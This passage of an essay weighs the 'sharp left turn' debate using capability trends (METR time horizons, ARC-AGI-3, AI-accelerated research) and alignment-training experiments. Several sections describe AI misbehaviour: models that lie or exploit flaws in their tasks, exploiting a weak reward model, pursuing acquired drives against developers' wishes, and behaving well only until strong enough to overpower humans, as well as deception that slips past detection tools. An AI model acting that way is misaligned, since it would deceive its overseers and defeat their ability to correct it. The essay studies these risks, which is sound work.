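METR's main measure is the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a model should succeed half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models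 now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

This is the fast expansion Cotra described, and it was faster than she expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February a new Claude model reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's later figure is closer to her first guess, but it comes from different tasks, so the comparison is loose. Her errors were about the speed of progress, and the horizons still show successive models improving over many months rather than in a single leap.

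The horizons also overstate how much ordinary work models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The gap exists partly because real projects are messier than test tasks, which is a reason to doubt that one number describes a model's ability.

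The example that Cotra's reader gave her has also begun to come true. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR cautions that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. If the estimate is about right, automating research has sped up progress well before AI could do all of the research, as Cotra expected.

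Ruthenis can still point to a possible mismatch between inner and outer progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, depart from their earlier trend while two broad capability indices do not. To explain this, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output. A break can evidently appear in one measure but not in another. But perplexity averages over all kinds of text, so a break in it is not evidence of a new planning mechanism.

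ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for gradualists. This benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without stating the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model of the same period, scored 79% on the standard setup.

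The games have many steps, so a modest gain in reliability could raise scores a lot. The rise from under 1% to over 60% in six months therefore may not reflect an equally abrupt change in underlying ability. Effort also affected the September model's score on the standard setup, which was 38.6% at medium effort, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum. Memory made the largest difference. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning. That added about 36 points at maximum effort without any change to the model's weights. This gain fits Byrnes's emphasis on accumulation, at least within a single game, better than it fits the idea of a new planner inside the network.

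The ARC-AGI-3 results are awkward for Ruthenis's argument because the benchmark resembles his own tic-tac-toe example, except that nobody explains the rules. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, invented a shorthand for planning, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. He could answer that the model was still recombining known modules, but then modules can do what he thought required fluid intelligence. Or he could say that the threshold has now been crossed, perhaps because reinforcement learning added something that larger language models alone would have lacked. In that case the new mechanism did not improve every skill at once, since two months later METR's staff found models' evaluation designs useless. Ruthenis allows for such a delay, although each month of wide use without a general jump makes it less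 plausible. Skills are also uneven on small tasks. In early 2026 a Claude model set up a way to play tic-tac-toe with a user on a digital whiteboard but lost the game.

Ruthenis's complaint that models produce no breakthroughs is out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof, which also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved Kakeya in three dimensions only the year before. It is hard to call these ideas stale, though they fall short of the new field of science that Ruthenis named as proof of general intelligence.

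For Cotra, the proof is compatible with gradual improvement, since a proof either works or doesn't, and a steadily improving prover will go suddenly from failing to succeeding on each problem. It is better evidence for Byrnes's view. The models found the proof on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed a day later. A checker can reject a bad proof, but it can't be used to choose which of countless lines of argument to pursue, so the models must have had considerable judgement about mathematics. They may well have acquired it by training on problems with checkable answers, which is how Pope said such progress would happen.

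## What remains of the warning without a single core

Many abilities can improve sharply at the same time even if no single mechanism produces them. In their 2022 account of the sharp left turn, Krakovna and colleagues listed several ways this could happen, and most require only that an AI gain something it can use alongside its existing skills.

### Jumps without a core

Some of their mechanisms involve learning that happens outside training. An AI could write notes to itself, or search for the prompts that make it perform best, and improve faster this way than through gradient descent. In the simplest case, developers might give a model a permanent store of knowledge that grows until it reaches some critical point. By then, their safety methods would have appeared to work on every version with less knowledge. Withholding memory might not prevent this, because a model's outputs can affect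 the world and return in its later inputs. The researchers also imagine a model reading an explanation of how to reason step by step, and then doing a week's worth of thinking with the computation it previously needed for a day's worth.

One proposal resembles Yudkowsky's core. Training might produce a general method of learning that replaces the network's rules of thumb. But their main explanation for an abrupt jump is a capability overhang, in which a system has many skills that it cannot use well until it gains one missing piece. The piece might be situational awareness, meaning the system understands that it is an AI and how its developers train and use it. They compare this to putting a few worked examples in a prompt, which can bring out an ability the model already had. No weights change when this happens, so an alignment method that works by adjusting weights cannot respond.

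Suppose a model's skill is 0.9 in chemistry, 0.8 in programming and 0.7 in persuasion, and its results in each field equal that skill multiplied by its ability to keep a long project on course. If that shared ability is 0.1, the results are 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, and the model looks useless in all three fields. If the shared ability rises to 0.9, the results become 0.81, 0.72 and 0.63, nine times as good as before, even though the model's skill in each field hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the results might well conclude that a core of intelligence had formed.

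An overhang is less alarming than a core in some ways. The results can never exceed the field skills of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, whereas Soares expects a system in his well to master fields that nobody trained it in. Developers could also measure the field skills separately and anticipate the danger. Finally, the results improve only as fast as the shared ability does. If that ability takes two years to improve, all three fields will improve together over those two years, which would satisfy Krakovna and colleagues' claim 1a (simultaneity) but not claim 1b (abruptness).

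The missing piece can still arrive suddenly if it is something developers switch on. The large gain on ARC-AGI-3 from preserving a model's earlier reasoning is the kind of effect an overhang would produce, but this is only one benchmark.

### Pope's two routes to fast progress

Pope thinks fast progress is possible without anything like the human leap, and he describes two feedback loops that could cause it. AI systems could do AI research, and progress could accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. Or they could gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments in very quick succession to become better at bioengineering.

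He expects either loop to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before it. Both already exist in mild forms, so developers can experiment on them to learn the risks. He also expects narrower gains than Soares does, because he thinks each field requires its own data.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, estimates how much automated research has sped up AI progress. It starts from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The forecasters calculate that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7, or about 2 to the power of 0.8. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their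 model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

The estimate could be much too high. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. But METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

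A factor of 1.7 is far smaller than the 100,000 that Pope calculated for culture, so his prediction of a less abrupt process looks right so far. His kink may still be ahead. If human and AI contributions simply add, humans supply 1 unit and AI supplies 0.7, so AI would overtake humans once the total passed 2. Real contributions don't add so neatly, but by this rough measure AI is close to overtaking humans.

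A small factor can still lead to very fast progress if it compounds. Suppose research doubles in speed each time it completes what used to be a year's work. The first such year takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, then 1.5, so four years of progress take 22.5 months and all later progress fits into another six weeks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Research also needs experiments and computing power, which may not speed up as much, so this extrapolation probably overestimates the speed of progress. But a process could be gradual in Pope's sense and still leave people only months to respond.

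### Whether alignment carries over

Slower progress helps only if alignment holds up as capabilities improve, and Pope expects that it mostly will. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and he does not expect catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs. The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The advances include a better balance between model size and amount of data, number formats that need less computation, and designs that let a model look up text. He thinks adding text look-up would disrupt the settings used for training on human feedback, but that ordinary engineering could fix this. He makes an exception for interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because a new design may have different workings.

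Pope didn't test the pairs, but he urged researchers to pick some at random and measure the interference. A commenter replied that the advances on his list are relatively small and that people should worry about larger ones. This seems fair, since nothing on the list resembles the burst of new abilities that Soares expects. Pope also considers the data-gathering loop riskier than a change of design, because a model gets its values mostly from its data. Training a model to act in some way makes similar actions more likely, which he considers manageable. He is less sure what happens in the long run when models learn from text that earlier models wrote.

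Pope also rejects Soares's main example of alignment failing. Soares treats humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and that misbehaved in another. But modern brains learn from birth in a world that already has condoms and ice cream, rather than learning on the savannah and then moving to a city. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs of the same design, and thinks we can learn little from their differences about how one trained AI will behave when its circumstances change.

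Byrnes accepts this version of the analogy and still finds a warning in it. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he imagines a demigod, Ev, who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. She wants people to pass on their genes, so she gives them hunger, pain and a taste for sugar, checks that these drives work in Africa at that time, and leaves. When she returns, people are playing video games, taking drugs that suppress the appetite she gave them, and having few children. The drives haven't changed, but people have used their knowledge to create options Ev never considered. Byrnes thinks AI systems that go on learning and inventing for themselves could surprise their developers in the same way.

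In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues for the opposite asymmetry to the one in the warning. Millidge notes that a reward model, which scores another model's outputs by how well they match what people want, is often just a small addition to a much larger network. This suggests that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Checking a proof is likewise easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Language models also learn human values from ordinary text, because people write about them constantly. And a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad, but there is no equally simple rule for acting effectively when it is unsure how the world works.

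Most of this concerns whether an AI can recognize what people want, while Soares's worry is about what it will pursue. A system could know that its developers would object to something and do it anyway. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes this point by distinguishing acting smart from acting aligned. Training favours simple solutions, which helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations, but the post argues that this doesn't help aligned behaviour as much. It also argues that the main problem probably won't be AIs that misunderstand what their supervisors want. Millidge admits that he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent, and that a powerful model trained against a weaker reward model may find outputs that score well without being good.

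Byrnes grants that people can have preferences about things they don't know how to do. For example, he doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. If humans stay involved at every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, and alignment may well keep up. He doubts this holds for AIs that generate, select and accumulate ideas on their own, because each round changes what the AI can do and perhaps how it understands its own goals. Such an AI might use its inventiveness only on the problem people gave it, or it might also look for new ways to satisfy whatever drives it acquired in training. He calls the claim that good motives will persist "neither fine-by-default nor doomed", though he leans towards pessimism about the whole process.

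Developers have advantages over Ev. They can watch their systems while the systems run, whereas she was away for 100,000 years. A commenter also pointed out that her instructions amounted to a few crude desires, while language models learn from philosophy, court decisions and written rules of conduct. Byrnes answered that good behaviour in today's models is not conclusive evidence of what will happen after this transition. That is reasonable, but it makes his warning nearly as hard to test as Ruthenis's threshold.

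### Experiments on alignment training

Researchers can at least test whether alignment training carries over to new tasks and survives training for other skills. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, comes close to the kind of test Pope proposed. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and added a training stage between its initial training on text and its later training in reasoning. They trained one version on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens (word fragments), in which fictional AIs chose to behave well. They trained a second on the same amount of text about AIs that behaved badly, and a third skipped the stage. All three then received the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

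On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the model trained on documents about good AIs ranked first and the one trained on documents about bad AIs ranked last, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in an earlier study, which reported about 75% aligned answers against 60%. The two kinds of document led to similar scores on five of seven conversational tests, and on one of the other two, the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. On tests where models acted as agents, the averages for all three versions were statistically indistinguishable.

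So this technique did not carry over well. But training in reasoning did not ruin the models' behaviour, since scores on six of the seven conversation tests improved as the training continued. OpenAI also cautions that it tried only one set of documents, which may have been too small.

Rewarding good behaviour directly worked much better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of training without these conversations on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and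 3 declines were statistically significant.

In another run, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. That model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on programming tasks. The model trained on all subjects also kept more of its good behaviour when the researchers later trained it to give bad medical advice. The contrast with the document study suggests that rewarding a model for acting well works better than giving it stories about AIs that do. However, the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

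Jagadeesh and colleagues also provide some evidence on Yudkowsky's claim that alignment has no simple core. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between alignment tests was only 0.107, and the first principal component explained 28.2% of the variance. Epoch AI found much higher correlations between capability benchmarks. Yudkowsky would expect such a difference, but the comparison is loose because Epoch AI's models differ more in age and general ability. Training on health conversations also improved scores on many of the other alignment tests, which suggests that the tests have something in common.

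Both experiments compare models of similar ability, so they show how far alignment spreads across subjects at one level of capability. Soares's claim is about what happens when capability rises a great deal. The closest evidence on that comes from successive models. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports the impression that more capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Models still sometimes lie or exploit flaws in their tasks, and a failure rate that is tolerable in a chatbot may not be tolerable in a system that runs a laboratory. In that case, the danger would grow without a sharp left turn, even while every measure of alignment improved.

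### Whether the warning needs a sudden threshold

In a later review of her team's 2022 post, Krakovna compared the sharp left turn with a more widely shared account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. That account requires capabilities to generalize far and humans to fail to intervene, but it doesn't require abilities to improve simultaneously or abruptly. It probably also requires alignment techniques to fail in some way on more powerful systems, for example because tools for detecting deceptive reasoning miss it. But Krakovna expects most such failures to have causes other than a jump in capability that makes the techniques fundamentally inadequate.

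Soares and Yudkowsky have also moved some way from the simple core. On the page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "Probably." They compare intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one more and runs away if it releases slightly more than one, though the underlying process is the same in both cases. They allow that the human threshold may have been a mixture of many factors, all of which had to be good enough, and that AI could improve sharply "once the last piece clicks into place". That piece might be long-term memory. This is much closer to a capability overhang than to the simple core of Yudkowsky's 2022 list.

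They say that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their conclusion. Their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, whether quickly or slowly. Thresholds still matter because they may leave little time to act after the danger becomes obvious.

In her 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier doubts that the book can do without a jump. The book claims that humanity gets only one real try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argues that this follows only if earlier systems are so different that studying them teaches nothing useful, and that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give developers more than one try. In a later comment, she withdrew her most extreme wording about an intelligence explosion, but maintained that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the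 first AGI and earlier systems.

According to the book, there is only one try because an AI is at first too weak to defeat humanity and later strong enough to succeed, so the methods must already work when it crosses from one state to the other. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that there is a wide range of capability in between. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when developers could correct them as they corrected successive language models. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their argument is a good one against a sudden crossing.

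The objection is weaker against a warning about gradual growth in capabilities. A system could become strong enough to defeat humanity in small steps, and a serious mistake after that point might still be impossible to undo. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this to people trying to enslave dragons, which roast their owners once grown, however slowly they grew. Slow growth gives the owners years of practice with nearly grown dragons, which helps a great deal unless the dragons are behaving well only because they are not yet strong enough to win. For AI, the benefit of gradual progress would depend on whether developers could detect that kind of deception, which a system could attempt without a single core of intelligence.
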